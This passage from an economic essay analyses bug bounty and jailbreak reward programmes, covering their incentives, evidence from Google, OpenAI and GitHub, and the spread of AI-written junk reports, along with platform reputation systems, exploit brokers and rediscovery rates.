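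Schechter also wanted the reward to measure security. If a $25,000 reward goes unclaimed for long enough, the company can argue that breaking its product costs more than $25,000, and customers can compare that figure with a competitor's. A company could also pay a third party to buy a flaw in a rival's product for $100, which would show that the rival's product costs no more than $100 to break. In Ozment's example, the third party does not tell the rival about the flaw, so the rival's customers remain exposed.

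An unclaimed reward is good evidence that a model is hard to break only if enough capable people are looking. On the table's assumptions, 45 researchers have a 10% chance of all missing a jailbreak that exists, while five have a 77% chance. A small private programme could go months without paying anyone even though its model is easy to break. The reward may also go unclaimed because several testers have jailbreaks but are waiting for a higher price, or have agreed not to report for less than $40,000.

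To prevent such agreements, Ozment proposes keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it includes everyone. But customers can't interpret an unclaimed reward without knowing roughly how many people are looking. When there are few testers, he would publish an approximate number to attract more, but that is also when collusion is easiest.

The company can also cheat, by having an accomplice report a flaw it already knew about so that a large reward resets. Ozment expects the embarrassment of another reported flaw to deter most companies. He is less confident about stopping an employee from planting a flaw and sharing the reward with an outside tester. An AI company's employee could do this without planting anything, by passing on a jailbreak that the company knew about but had not yet fixed.

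### Evidence from software bounties

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimated how the number of valid reports changes with the size of the bounty. It used HackerOne data from August 2014 to January 2020, with more than 3,800 observations, each covering one programme for one month. At the median, the price elasticity (the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward) was between 0.1 and 0.2. A typical programme in the sample, which received four valid reports a month, could expect about 0.3 to 0.6 more if it doubled its bounties.

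They conclude that money is not the main motive for most researchers and that small companies can run useful programmes on modest budgets. Ng worked for HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion. They also lacked the data to control for the severity of the flaws. Severe flaws take longer to find and earn more, so this omission probably makes researchers look less responsive to money than they are. HackerOne managers told them that newcomers care little about the size of the reward, while the best researchers care more.

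Google's experience supports the managers. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024 and left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. Most of them work at Google, which gave them access to the company's records on 957 flaws reported by 487 researchers in 2023 and 2024. The table shows two overlapping groups of reports.

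| | Flaws per month, before | Flaws per month, after | Average payment, before | Average payment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | $2,292 | $7,558 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 4.67 | $5,064 | $13,017 |

Reports of severe flaws rose by 55% while the average payment for them more than tripled, an elasticity of 0.24, which is not far above Sridhar and Ng's estimate. The elasticity for exceptional reports was much higher, at 1.34, although the margin of error runs from 0.36 to 5.39. Google received three more reports a month of flaws in the most sensitive products than before.

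Google's monthly spending on severe flaws rose from about $22,600 to $115,900, an increase of roughly $17,000 for each additional flaw. That is more than double the new average payment, because Google also paid more for flaws that researchers would have reported anyway. It may still be good value for a flaw that could expose millions of accounts.

Some of the increase may have had other causes. The total number of flaws rose by 37%, but a statistical test for a sudden jump in July 2024 was inconclusive. The evidence is stronger for the most sensitive products, where the test found a jump, and there was no significant change in two Google programmes that kept their old rewards. Google's reviewers also knew about the new rewards when they graded the reports, which could have affected their grades.

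The higher rewards attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers, though not more newcomers each month, and existing participants turned to more valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws incidentally and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, while a smaller number of professionals go where the pay is best. Google may therefore have gained some of its reports by drawing professionals away from other companies.

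Interviews in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) fit this account, though the numbers are tiny. Three specialists in severe flaws cared most about large rewards. Three others chose programmes by their rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws, because they doubted they would find anything worse. One interviewee reported flaws whether or not anyone paid.

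OpenAI also raised its maximum security reward, from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, but nobody has analysed the results as carefully. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*, it had by then rewarded 209 submissions in about two years. A year later, DIGIT found a total of 417 on Bugcrowd's page, so the rate had risen from about nine a month to about 17. The new maximum can explain only part of this increase, since OpenAI also released many new products that year and researchers acquired better tools.

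Findings may also grow faster than the number of people searching. Sridhar and Ng cite a study by Maillart and colleagues in which the number of bugs a HackerOne programme received grew faster than the number of hackers enrolled. This suggests that software has many flaws for different people to find, whereas the earlier table covers a single jailbreak. A flagship model probably has many jailbreaks too, though its developer may treat related ones as duplicates.

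### When a report costs almost nothing to write

Wang and colleagues ended their main study in December 2024 partly to avoid the effects of AI tools, which flooded bounty programmes with poor reports in 2025. If an AI tool can write a plausible report for $1, and the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $5,000, the sender receives $5 per report on average. If checking each report takes $200 of an engineer's time, the developer spends about $200,000 on checking for every valid report.

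Even a milder flood is costly. At Sophos's acceptance rate of about 19%, a programme that spends $200 checking each report spends about $1,050 for each valid one. If senders add four worthless reports for every report the programme used to receive, the valid share falls below 4% and the checking cost per valid report rises to about $5,260. Good researchers also wait longer for an answer, and more of them will report duplicates because flaws stay unfixed for longer.

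AI also helps competent researchers find real flaws, but it does not necessarily raise their pay. If a tool doubles a researcher's chance of success from 5% to 10%, but wide use of similar tools cuts the chance of being first from 60% to 30%, the search is still worth $1,500. The researcher may gain by spending fewer hours on it, but the developer has more reports of the same flaw to sort through.

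GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, restructured its bounty programme in July 2026 because its queue of reports kept growing. In a post earlier that year, GitHub described a sharp rise in reports that had no working demonstration or that described theoretical attacks that didn't hold up when checked. It said that some other companies had closed their programmes. It didn't object to researchers using AI, as long as they checked the results before submitting them.

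GitHub now pays most researchers much less than the members of a permanent, invitation-only VIP programme.

| Severity | Public programme | VIP programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News calculates in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that GitHub cut payments in its public programme by at least half at every severity. It reports that GitHub previously paid between $20,000 and more than $30,000 for a critical flaw. GitHub now pays a fixed amount for each severity instead of a range, so researchers can predict the payment more easily, though they still cannot predict which severity GitHub will choose.

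To qualify for GitHub's VIP programme, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub explains that "you don't earn more by submitting more". That is mostly true, but seven low findings, worth $1,750 in total, qualify a researcher just as one $10,000 critical finding does. A newcomer who finds a critical flaw gets at least $20,000 less for it than a VIP would, and benefits from membership only by finding more flaws later.

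The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data for a vast number of other programs, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Ending the bounty removes the incentive to send junk in the hope of a payment. If Sridhar and Ng are right that many researchers care little about money, curl will still receive some good reports for free, but professional researchers will probably stop sending them.

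### OpenAI's higher rewards

OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the company's programming interface can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The $100,000 limit for exceptional flaws has not changed since OpenAI set it in March 2025, so the new money goes mainly to findings that researchers have a realistic chance of making.

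The much-publicised $172,000 comes from multiplying that limit by three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the multipliers as 1.30 for a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, plus a bonus for a researcher in the highest of five loyalty tiers. The exact total is $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15:

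$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

This is an illustration by OpenAI, and nobody has yet received that amount. Clubic reports that in a more ordinary OpenAI example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, the reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577. That matches a base of $30,000 with all three bonuses. On the same base, a newcomer who writes an excellent report about an old feature would get $34,500, still more than five times the earlier $6,500. In the participation calculation, with the same 5% and 60%, raising the reward from $6,500 to $30,000 makes the search worth $900 instead of $195.

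OpenAI's loyalty scheme puts newcomers at much less of a disadvantage than GitHub's VIP programme does. OpenAI's highest tier adds 15% to a reward, while GitHub pays VIPs at least three times what it pays others for the same critical flaw. OpenAI's smaller bonus also gives experienced researchers less reason to stay. For work on new features, timing matters more than loyalty, which makes sense because fewer people have examined a new feature and a finder is more likely to be first.

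OpenAI also applies the new amounts to reports it had not yet paid for, and it will make up the difference on bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the change. Without such a rule, anyone who suspected rewards were about to rise would have a reason to hold back a report, as in Schechter's auction. GitHub honoured its old, higher rates for reports that arrived before 27 July, so finders there had a reason to hurry.

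The two companies may disagree less than their rewards suggest. OpenAI had been paying little for serious flaws. Punto Informatico mentions a $5,000 award to Parameter Labs for a flaw that exposed private chats. Both companies now concentrate money on severe flaws and well-documented reports. OpenAI has not presented its higher rewards as a response to AI-written reports, but its engineers use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, which should make reports easier to check. More reports should also be duplicates, since OpenAI will find some flaws before outsiders do. The increase covers only security flaws, not jailbreaks.

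### Deposits, invitations and proof

A small charge could stop the $1 reports. Schechter's scheme would let the third party charge testers the cost of handling a report, and Ozment would reduce the fee for testers who had registered in advance. A refundable deposit is fairer, because only people who send worthless reports lose it. With a $5,000 reward, a $20 deposit deters anyone whose report has less than about a 0.4% chance of being accepted. A $200 deposit, enough to pay for the checking, deters anyone with less than about a 4% chance. A careful researcher with a 50% chance of success would still gain about $2,400 on average.

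But $200 is a lot of money for some good researchers. Sridhar and Ng note that 27% of bounty researchers were full-time students, and many people live where $200 is several weeks' pay. A deposit also gives the developer another way to cheat, unless someone else holds the money and returns it for duplicates and honest mistakes. An ordinary user who finds a flaw by accident is unlikely to pay to report it. A developer that requires deposits should therefore keep a free route for people who report a flaw without claiming a reward.

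Requiring an invitation shuts out more people than requiring a deposit. On average, public programmes on HackerOne engaged 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports, according to Sridhar and Ng. A private programme can be just as productive if it invites skilled researchers. If five researchers each have a 20% chance of finding a jailbreak, at least one will find it 67% of the time, about as often as with 23 researchers who each have a 5% chance. Each of the five can expect about $6,700 from a $50,000 reward, compared with $1,500 for each of the 23, so skilled researchers have a much stronger reason to take part.

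The difficulty is identifying those five. Developers can look at past findings, qualifications and employers, but all of these favour people who are already established. Some programmes also restrict nationality or location. Certain Pentagon programmes, for example, accept only researchers based in the United States. GitHub allows newcomers up to four submissions before they have established a record on HackerOne. If their reports succeeded at the average rate for Sophos, 43% of newcomers would use all four without a success.

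A program can screen reports by the proof they contain instead of by who sent them. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, while OpenAI accepts reports without one and pays 15% more for high-quality ones. GitHub's rule saves more checking time, but it is harder on researchers who notice a real weakness and lack the skill to exploit it, or who could only prove it by opening other people's data. GitHub gives company merchandise instead of money for reports that lead to a fix but show no significant security impact.

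A jailbreak is easier to prove than most software flaws because the prompt itself demonstrates the flaw. A developer with a preset list of questions can test every submitted prompt automatically and have a person review only those that the model did not refuse. That should make it practical to accept jailbreaks from strangers without requiring a deposit or an invitation, at least where the harmful subject is narrow enough to test.

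The same rule would exclude many people with evidence of a dangerous capability. A biologist may notice that a model gives unusually good advice about a hazardous procedure, but the only convincing demonstration might be an expensive laboratory trial that no responsible person would run without approval and funding.

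## When reputation makes a buyer pay

In most bounty programmes, the finder hands over the finding before the developer decides what to pay, and the rules leave the developer plenty of room to refuse. Microsoft, for example, may reject at its "sole discretion" any submission to its AI bounty that it decides does not meet the criteria. A developer that could use such a clause to avoid paying may still pay, because it wants other people to submit findings in future.

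### What a refusal costs the developer

The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe any real company. A developer owes a reward R for a report that it has already read. Refusing saves R once. But a share q of the people who would have sent it findings hear of the refusal and stay away for good. The developer had expected n reports in each period. Each would have been worth V and cost R, for a gain of V − R. A dollar next period is worth δ dollars now, where δ is less than 1, and the sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … comes to δ/(1 − δ). The developer does better to pay if

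R ≤ q × [δ/(1 − δ)] × n × (V − R).

Let R be $50,000, V $100,000 and δ 0.9, so that all future periods together count nine times as much as the current one. If a developer expects ten reports a period and every seller hears about its refusals to pay, it would lose $4.5 million by keeping the $50,000, so it pays. If it expects one report every ten periods and only a tenth of sellers hear about its refusals, it would lose $4,500, so it keeps the money.

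| Reports per period (n) | Share who hear and leave (q) | Future gain lost | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $4,500,000 | Yes |
| 10 | 1% | $45,000 | No |
| 1 | 100% | $450,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 10% | $45,000 | No |
| 0.1 | 100% | $45,000 | No |
| 0.1 | 10% | $4,500 | No |

With these values, the developer pays whenever q × n is at least one ninth. Publicity alone won't make a developer pay if it expects to buy almost nothing, as the fifth row shows. A very large buyer has reason to pay even with little publicity. Google paid 632 researchers in 2023, according to figures Wang and colleagues cite. If each researcher sends one report a year, and each report is worth twice its reward, Google would lose by cheating even if only one seller in 5,700 left as a result.

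The formula assumes that all rewards are the same size, so it leaves out a risk to anyone who finds something exceptional. A developer that expects one ordinary report per period, and would lose half its sellers by cheating, has $225,000 of future gains at stake. It will honour rewards up to that amount but be tempted to avoid paying a larger one. Years of prompt $50,000 payments are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a $300,000 finding.

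The future also matters less to a developer that expects to stop needing outsiders soon. If it thinks its own AI tools will find most flaws within a few years, δ might be 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the multiplier falls from nine to one. Some sellers would also keep reporting to a developer that paid badly, though rudeness might drive them away. Eight of the 24 researchers interviewed for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* said other things mattered to them more than money.

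### How later sellers protect a one-off seller

This condition can hold even if the same finder never comes back. A biologist who stumbles on one jailbreak and never looks for another has no future reports to withhold, but other people do. A researcher who sees a developer refuse a good report will expect the same treatment and spend the next few weeks on another company's product. The threat of losing these researchers' reports helps the biologist, even if they act only in their own interest.

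Reputation makes a buyer pay only if later sellers learn what happened and can tell an unfair refusal from a fair one. Honest programmes reject most of the reports they receive, and some people complain even when the rejection was fair. Suppose that 5% of reports to honest developers end in a public complaint, compared with 20% of reports to dishonest ones, and that a researcher thinks one developer in ten is dishonest. If the researcher picks one of a developer's past reports at random and finds that it ended in a complaint, the chance that the developer is dishonest rises from 10% to 31%. If a second randomly chosen report also ended in a complaint, the chance rises to 64%. If a non-disclosure agreement keeps both finders quiet, the chance stays at 10%.

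### What outsiders cannot see

Non-disclosure agreements are the most obvious obstacle to learning whether a buyer treats researchers fairly, since those covering biological jailbreaks can extend to correspondence about payment. Private programmes are another obstacle. Ten of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied run programmes whose scope only invited researchers can see, so a researcher deciding whether to join may have no way to find out how earlier participants fared.

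Outsiders may know all the facts in a dispute over severity and still be unable to say who is right. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. The reviewers closed the reports as "informative", which meant that they acknowledged the reports but paid nothing for them. They wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys, which GitGuardian could have obtained only by carrying out an attack. It can be reasonable for a reviewer to ask for evidence of harm even when a careful finder has good reason not to produce it.

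A claim that a report is a duplicate is harder to check, because the evidence is in the developer's own records. An outsider would have to read both reports, and one of them belongs to a stranger. Some programmes let the second finder read the original report. Four interviewees in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives* said that this assured them the managers were not lying, even when they got no reward. Sharing the original is easy for the developer, but it would be risky if the report described a biological jailbreak that still works.

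Someone who has reported a jailbreak can at least keep trying it. If it stops working a week after the developer rejects the report, the finder has reason to suspect that the developer used the report without paying. But the developer may have fixed the flaw by accident while retraining the model, or because of someone else's report, and a finder who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot tell anyone about the timing.

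### Complaints and documented disputes

The best evidence on how finders experience buyers comes from *Bug Hunters' Perspectives*, which asked 56 bounty hunters to list what mattered to them, had another 159 rate those factors, and then interviewed 24. The most common complaints were slow or missing replies, listed by 30 of the 56, and dissatisfaction with the replies, listed by 26. Sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a programme's evaluation of a bug, usually about its severity, whether it was a duplicate, or permission to publish.

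Eight interviewees blamed bad decisions on managers who had misunderstood the report. Five suspected that companies trick hunters to avoid paying. One described a programme that asked for more information, fixed the bug in the meantime, lowered its severity and then stopped answering. The calculation predicts this behaviour from a developer with little to lose, but the account comes from only one side. Each interviewee discussed only some topics, so these counts do not show how common the problems are.

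A company that lowers a report's severity rating may be correcting an inflated one. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024), a maintainer described reports as "almost guaranteed to be high severity" because hunters tick the highest options in the hope of a larger bounty.

Hunters do consider how programmes behave to some extent. Fifteen of the 56 listed a programme's reputation as a reason to choose it, and the raters gave reputation about 70% as much weight as the reward. Ten interviewees said they judge programmes by their published reports, partly because these show how staff talk to researchers. So q is above zero for programmes that let people publish.

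BGR's *AMD Refuses To Pay A $10,000 Bug Bounty For A Flaw* reports that Paul, a 22-year-old programmer in New Zealand, found a flaw in the chipmaker AMD's update program that let an attacker on the same network path make it run malicious software. Such a flaw would normally earn $10,000, but AMD refused to pay because its rules excluded attacks that intercept network traffic. Paul had to take down his blog post while AMD worked on a fix, which took 124 days.

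The published terms included the exclusion, so AMD could say it had broken no promise. If it paid for one excluded flaw, it could also expect claims for many others. But it used Paul's report and gave him nothing. Going by the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), AMD seems to have reopened the case under public pressure, which appears to have led to a fix but no payment. The newsletter advises finders to agree on a publication date before handing over any details.

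AMD then allegedly changed its rules so that finders must also keep quiet about flaws outside the programme's scope, according to SC Media's *AMD faces backlash over alleged bug bounty denial and changed disclosure rules*. *AMD denies researcher $10,000 bug bounty reward* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the change as retroactive. Whatever AMD's reasons, such a rule lowers q. The next person whose report AMD excludes will find it harder to warn others, so AMD can refuse that person with less risk to its reputation.

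In the documented AI cases, companies mostly paid little and kept quiet. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, showed that he could hijack AI agents made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid him $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of them published an advisory. Guan made the $100 payment public, so other researchers can decide whether a similar attack is worth their time.

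OpenAI acted faster when the security start-up Hacktron got into some employees' accounts and the company's internal code in July 2026. It fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. That looks low for a way into one of the most valuable companies in the world, but OpenAI did pay. Hacktron announced the breach in September. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, as Pogorelec reported, and topped up some recent awards. Nothing in the reporting links the two events, but a company that adds to past awards presumably cares what researchers think of it.

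### Six rewards in OpenAI's safety programme

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people write about AI risk, raises a more general suspicion about OpenAI. It noted that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities. The average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum, so every award in those months must have been $250.

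The author offers three explanations. OpenAI's systems may already be mostly robust, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. The author thinks the first is most likely, but adds that nobody outside OpenAI can know, because it does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, or why. By early June 2026, nobody, including OpenAI, had replied under the essay.

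Six awards may also be less striking than the essay suggests. It dates the programme to July 2025, but Help Net Security reported on it as a public programme in March 2026. Six awards would be a slow start for a programme two or three months old, but after ten months they would suggest that it hardly functions. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, the flaws many outsiders would be most likely to find.

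OpenAI has not published how many reports it received. Six awards would be generous if it received ten reports, but if it received 2,000, they could mean either that the grading was unfair or that most of the reports were worthless. Publishing the total would not reveal how any attack works. The author also asks for more detail, including real examples of accepted and rejected reports with reasons, edited so that nobody can reuse the attacks. This would save researchers from working on things that OpenAI will not buy, and the author argues that it could help AI companies earn a reputation for paying fairly.

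### Platforms as record keepers and mediators

HackerOne and Bugcrowd, the two best-known bounty platforms, are well placed to track how buyers behave because they deal with hundreds of companies and many thousands of researchers. According to Oyama and colleagues, the company sets the scope and the bounties, while the platform receives and reviews reports, handles disputes and passes on the payments. The platform also decides which researchers may take part.

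Platforms publish some information about buyers in directories, which list programmes side by side with figures such as expected bounties and response times. Three interviewees in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives* wanted more statistics, and one wanted to see other hunters' feedback on each programme. Platforms could usefully add the number of reports that a company closed without payment and then acted on. AMD's entry would have shown at least one such report. The finder or the company would have to tell the platform about the fix, but finders would have good reason to do so.

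When a finder disputes a decision, the platform can mediate, although it generally cannot overrule the company. Five interviewees viewed this mediation positively, mainly because platform staff can explain a technical flaw to a manager who has not understood it. Eight viewed it negatively. One said he could only prompt the platform every two weeks and saw no sign that anything happened in between. Mediation can correct a mistake, but a company that understands the report and does not want to pay can ignore the mediator.

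The companies pay the platforms to host their programmes, and four interviewees thought that this biased mediation in the companies' favour. Platforms do have a reason to favour clients, because an offended client can take its fees elsewhere, while losing one researcher does a platform little harm. But a platform has nothing to sell without good researchers, so it should resist cheating that would drive many of them away. It has less reason to help one researcher in a quiet dispute with a large client. A mediator would be easier to trust if its fee came equally from both sides, or from a fund that the client could not withdraw.

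### The finder's own record

Platforms keep much more precise records on sellers than on buyers. On HackerOne, a finder gains 7 reputation points for a report that leads to a fix and none for an "informative" report. HackerOne deducts 5 points for a report marked "not applicable" and 10 for spam. A researcher whose failed reports are all marked "not applicable" has to succeed more than 42% of the time to gain points. The company chooses the label, so a finder can lose both the reward and some standing with other companies through the same decision.

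That standing helps explain why a developer might pay a known finder before seeing everything. In the earlier example based on Leppälä's account, a $50,000 jailbreak was worth only $15,000 to a developer that saw a 30% chance that the finder had it and would deliver it. If the finder had a long record, the developer might see a 95% chance that the finder had the jailbreak and a 95% chance that the finder would deliver it once paid. The finder could then ask for about $45,000 without revealing any of the prompt.

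A finder's good record is evidence of skill, and the prospect of future sales is a reason to be honest. Suppose a finder expects to make one $45,000 sale every two years. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.9, those sales are worth about $200,000 today, before the cost of finding anything, so selling a fake jailbreak for $45,000 would be a bad bargain if buyers found out. Someone who expects no more sales does not have this reason to be honest. The developer and finder could also split the risk, with the developer paying $20,000 on receiving a description and the rest after a successful test.

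In practice, a track record seems to bring researchers access and attention more often than advance payment. Microsoft invited up to 45 researchers to a live hacking event based on their recent awards or their results in a qualifying contest. Only they could claim the $250 to $30,000 Microsoft offered for flaws in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant in February and March 2026. Miller relied on personal contacts when he tried to sell his exploits.

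A good record may also help a finder in close cases. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,942 public HackerOne reports and found 259 pairs that described nearly the same flaw but had different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the finder with the higher reputation got the better result, and in 25% the finder with the lower reputation did. The rest were ties. They also trained a program to predict which reports reviewers would reject. Among the reports it marked as invalid, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from finders with high reputations and 31% of those from finders with low ones.

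This does not prove favouritism, because the two reports in a pair could go to different companies, where the same flaw may matter more or less. In one example, a finder with 8,342 points succeeded at a software company and one with 44 points failed at Kubernetes, an open-source project whose public website had little for an attacker to exploit. Zheng and colleagues took the scores from finders' profiles, and each success adds points, so the link may exist partly because success raises reputation. Still, nine interviewees in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives* said that programmes do not take hunters seriously if they lack a reputation.

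Platforms have given more weight to researchers' records since AI-written reports began to fill their queues. Oyama and colleagues list several rules that do this. The Node.js programme on HackerOne accepts no reports from new researchers without a record. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, limits newcomers to one report a day until one earns a payment. Sherlock, another platform, had a rule before the surge in AI-written reports. Since July 2023 it has withheld payouts from researchers with too few valid reports or too low a share of valid ones.

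Such rules can hurt the companies they are meant to help. Oyama and colleagues model a race between researchers and attackers to find the same severe flaws, with participation rules that burden only the researchers. In their base case, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs the company nothing, its total costs rise by 9%, because attackers find more of the flaws first. The more expensive reviewing is, the more the company saves by receiving fewer reports, and when reviewing is expensive enough, stricter rules lower its total costs. Companies that would lose more from a breach benefit only at higher review costs. The model covers burdens that also fall on experienced researchers, such as deposits and Sherlock's thresholds, so it does not directly measure the effect of shutting out beginners.

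Beginners need a reputation to get a fair hearing for their reports, but they have to submit valid reports to earn one. A persistent researcher can build a reputation by first reporting small flaws to programmes that accept anyone. This does not help a person who has made one important discovery and does not expect to make another, because they have no smaller findings to report first.

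## Brokers, few buyers and one-off discoveries

Someone with a single finding to sell may also not know who buys such findings or what they pay. Charlie Miller, who had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), twice had this problem when he tried to sell an exploit, and his paper gives dates and sums for both attempts.

### Two attempted sales

In June 2005 Miller found a flaw in a common Linux service that let an attacker break in remotely. The NSA reviewed whether he was free to sell it, and did not approve the sale until 27 July 2006. A friend whose company had government contacts then offered it to several agencies in return for 10% of the price. One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little. But the organisation would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and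 it did not yet work on that version.

He handed the exploit over on 11 August so that the buyer could try to adapt it. Two weeks later the buyer was still deciding and had not paid him, and he had nothing left to withhold. He posted a hash of the exploit to support his claim to it, and on 28 August he accepted an unconditional $50,000, which the buyer paid on 8 September. Taking that instead of a conditional $80,000 made sense if he thought the chance of meeting the condition was below 62.5%. He never learned whether the price was fair, and thought it might have been off by a factor of ten or more.

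The second exploit used a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint that an acquaintance discovered on 20 January 2007. Miller offered it to the government five days later and to security companies on 10 February. He guessed it was worth $50,000 to the government or $20,000 to a company. Some offers were as low as $5,000. One foreign company first offered $8,000 and then agreed to $12,000, and he was ready to send the exploit before being paid. Then he learned that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on 13 February, 24 days after the discovery, and the sale fell through.

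### Unknown prices and exclusive rights

Economists call a market thin when it has so few buyers, sellers or sales that no reliable price forms. In 2007, the public figures Miller could collect suggested that a flaw in Internet Explorer, then the most popular web browser, was worth anything from $5,000 to $250,000. He had no central place to look for buyers, so he called people he knew. He believed the PowerPoint sale would have taken only a day or two if he had known which company to call first.

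Buyers can also leave. Google's bounty for its open-source software stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026, after a surge of mostly invalid automated submissions. Researchers who were partway through an investigation lost the obvious buyer for their work. Google still honours earlier reports, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), and directs researchers to its other programmes, some of which may accept the same flaw.

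Buyers usually pay the highest prices only if the seller agrees not to sell to anyone else. But the seller still knows the exploit after the sale, and the buyer would struggle to prove that a leaked copy came from the seller. Suppose an exploit is worth $100,000 to an agency that alone has it, and $20,000 if others have it too. If the agency thinks there is a 30% chance that a seller it doesn't know will resell the exploit, it should offer no more than $76,000. Miller thought his personal contacts helped the Linux sale partly because they gave the buyer some confidence that he would not resell.

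The buyer could instead pay in instalments that stop if the flaw becomes public. This gives the seller a reason to stay quiet but also makes the seller bear the loss if someone else discovers the flaw. A developer that plans to fix the flaw needs exclusive rights less. It mainly needs the finder to keep the details from attackers until the fix is ready.

### How long a finding keeps its value

When Miller wrote, some researchers thought independent rediscovery was fairly rare. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, later studied more than 200 exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws within a year, but they could not count people who found the same flaws and kept them secret. That same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public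 bug records to estimate a rate of 15% to 20%.

At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, a seller would lose little on average by waiting. One exploit broker told Miller that sales sometimes took more than four months. Over four months, the risk is about 2%, or an average loss of roughly $970 on a $50,000 exploit.

AI tools have probably greatly raised the risk that others will find the same flaw. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, said on a security mailing list that independent groups using language models have reported the same flaw during its embargo, when only the developer and a few others are supposed to know about it (Lang, 2026). Anthropic also reports a rising rate of rediscovery, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Google's security team Project Zero now publishes flaws 90 days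 after reporting them, whether or not the developer has a fix, and will cut this to 30 days in January 2028. One reason is the greater chance that several parties will find the same bug, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

None of these accounts gives a rate to compare with RAND's. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, but that number would rise with the volume of reports even if each flaw were no easier to find. The volume is large. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that organisations testing important software with Anthropic's models found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026.

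If the chance of rediscovery were 20% a month, a sale that took four months would fail 59% of the time, and the average loss on a $50,000 exploit would be about $29,500. The seller should therefore take a much lower offer today. This favours programmes with posted prices over slow private negotiations.

When AI speeds up rediscovery, a report loses value to the developer only if defenders speed up more than attackers do. Suppose attackers would do $100,000 of damage if they found a flaw first, and that each month attackers and defenders have equal, small chances of finding it. Attackers would find it first about half the time, so an immediate report is worth about $50,000 to the developer. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, and the product stays in use until somebody finds the flaw, attackers still find it first about half the time and the report is worth the same.

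Developers have some advantage in that race because they can search their code before releasing it. The Hacker News reports that a small Google model found 55 confirmed flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Google ran the test itself, and nobody has independently verified it. All this evidence concerns ordinary software, and nobody appears to have measured how often people rediscover jailbreaks. A jailbreak can also lose its value when the developer replaces the model.

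### What published prices show

Brokers that sell exploits to governments advertise far higher prices than Miller received. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million in 2024 for a complete attack on an iPhone. The Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million in 2023 for attacks on iPhones and Android phones. These figures attract sellers and publicity, and a broker can advertise a large sum for an attack that nobody has.

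Actual payments rarely become public. A US senator revealed in 2017 that the FBI had paid $900,000 to get into the phone of a gunman from an attack in San Bernardino, California. Peter Williams, a former executive at a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling stolen exploit components to a Russian broker. His contracts promised about $4 million, including later payments for support, but he had received about $1.3 million. His illegal sale is a poor guide to what an honest seller could earn, but it shows that a seller can receive far less than the agreed price.

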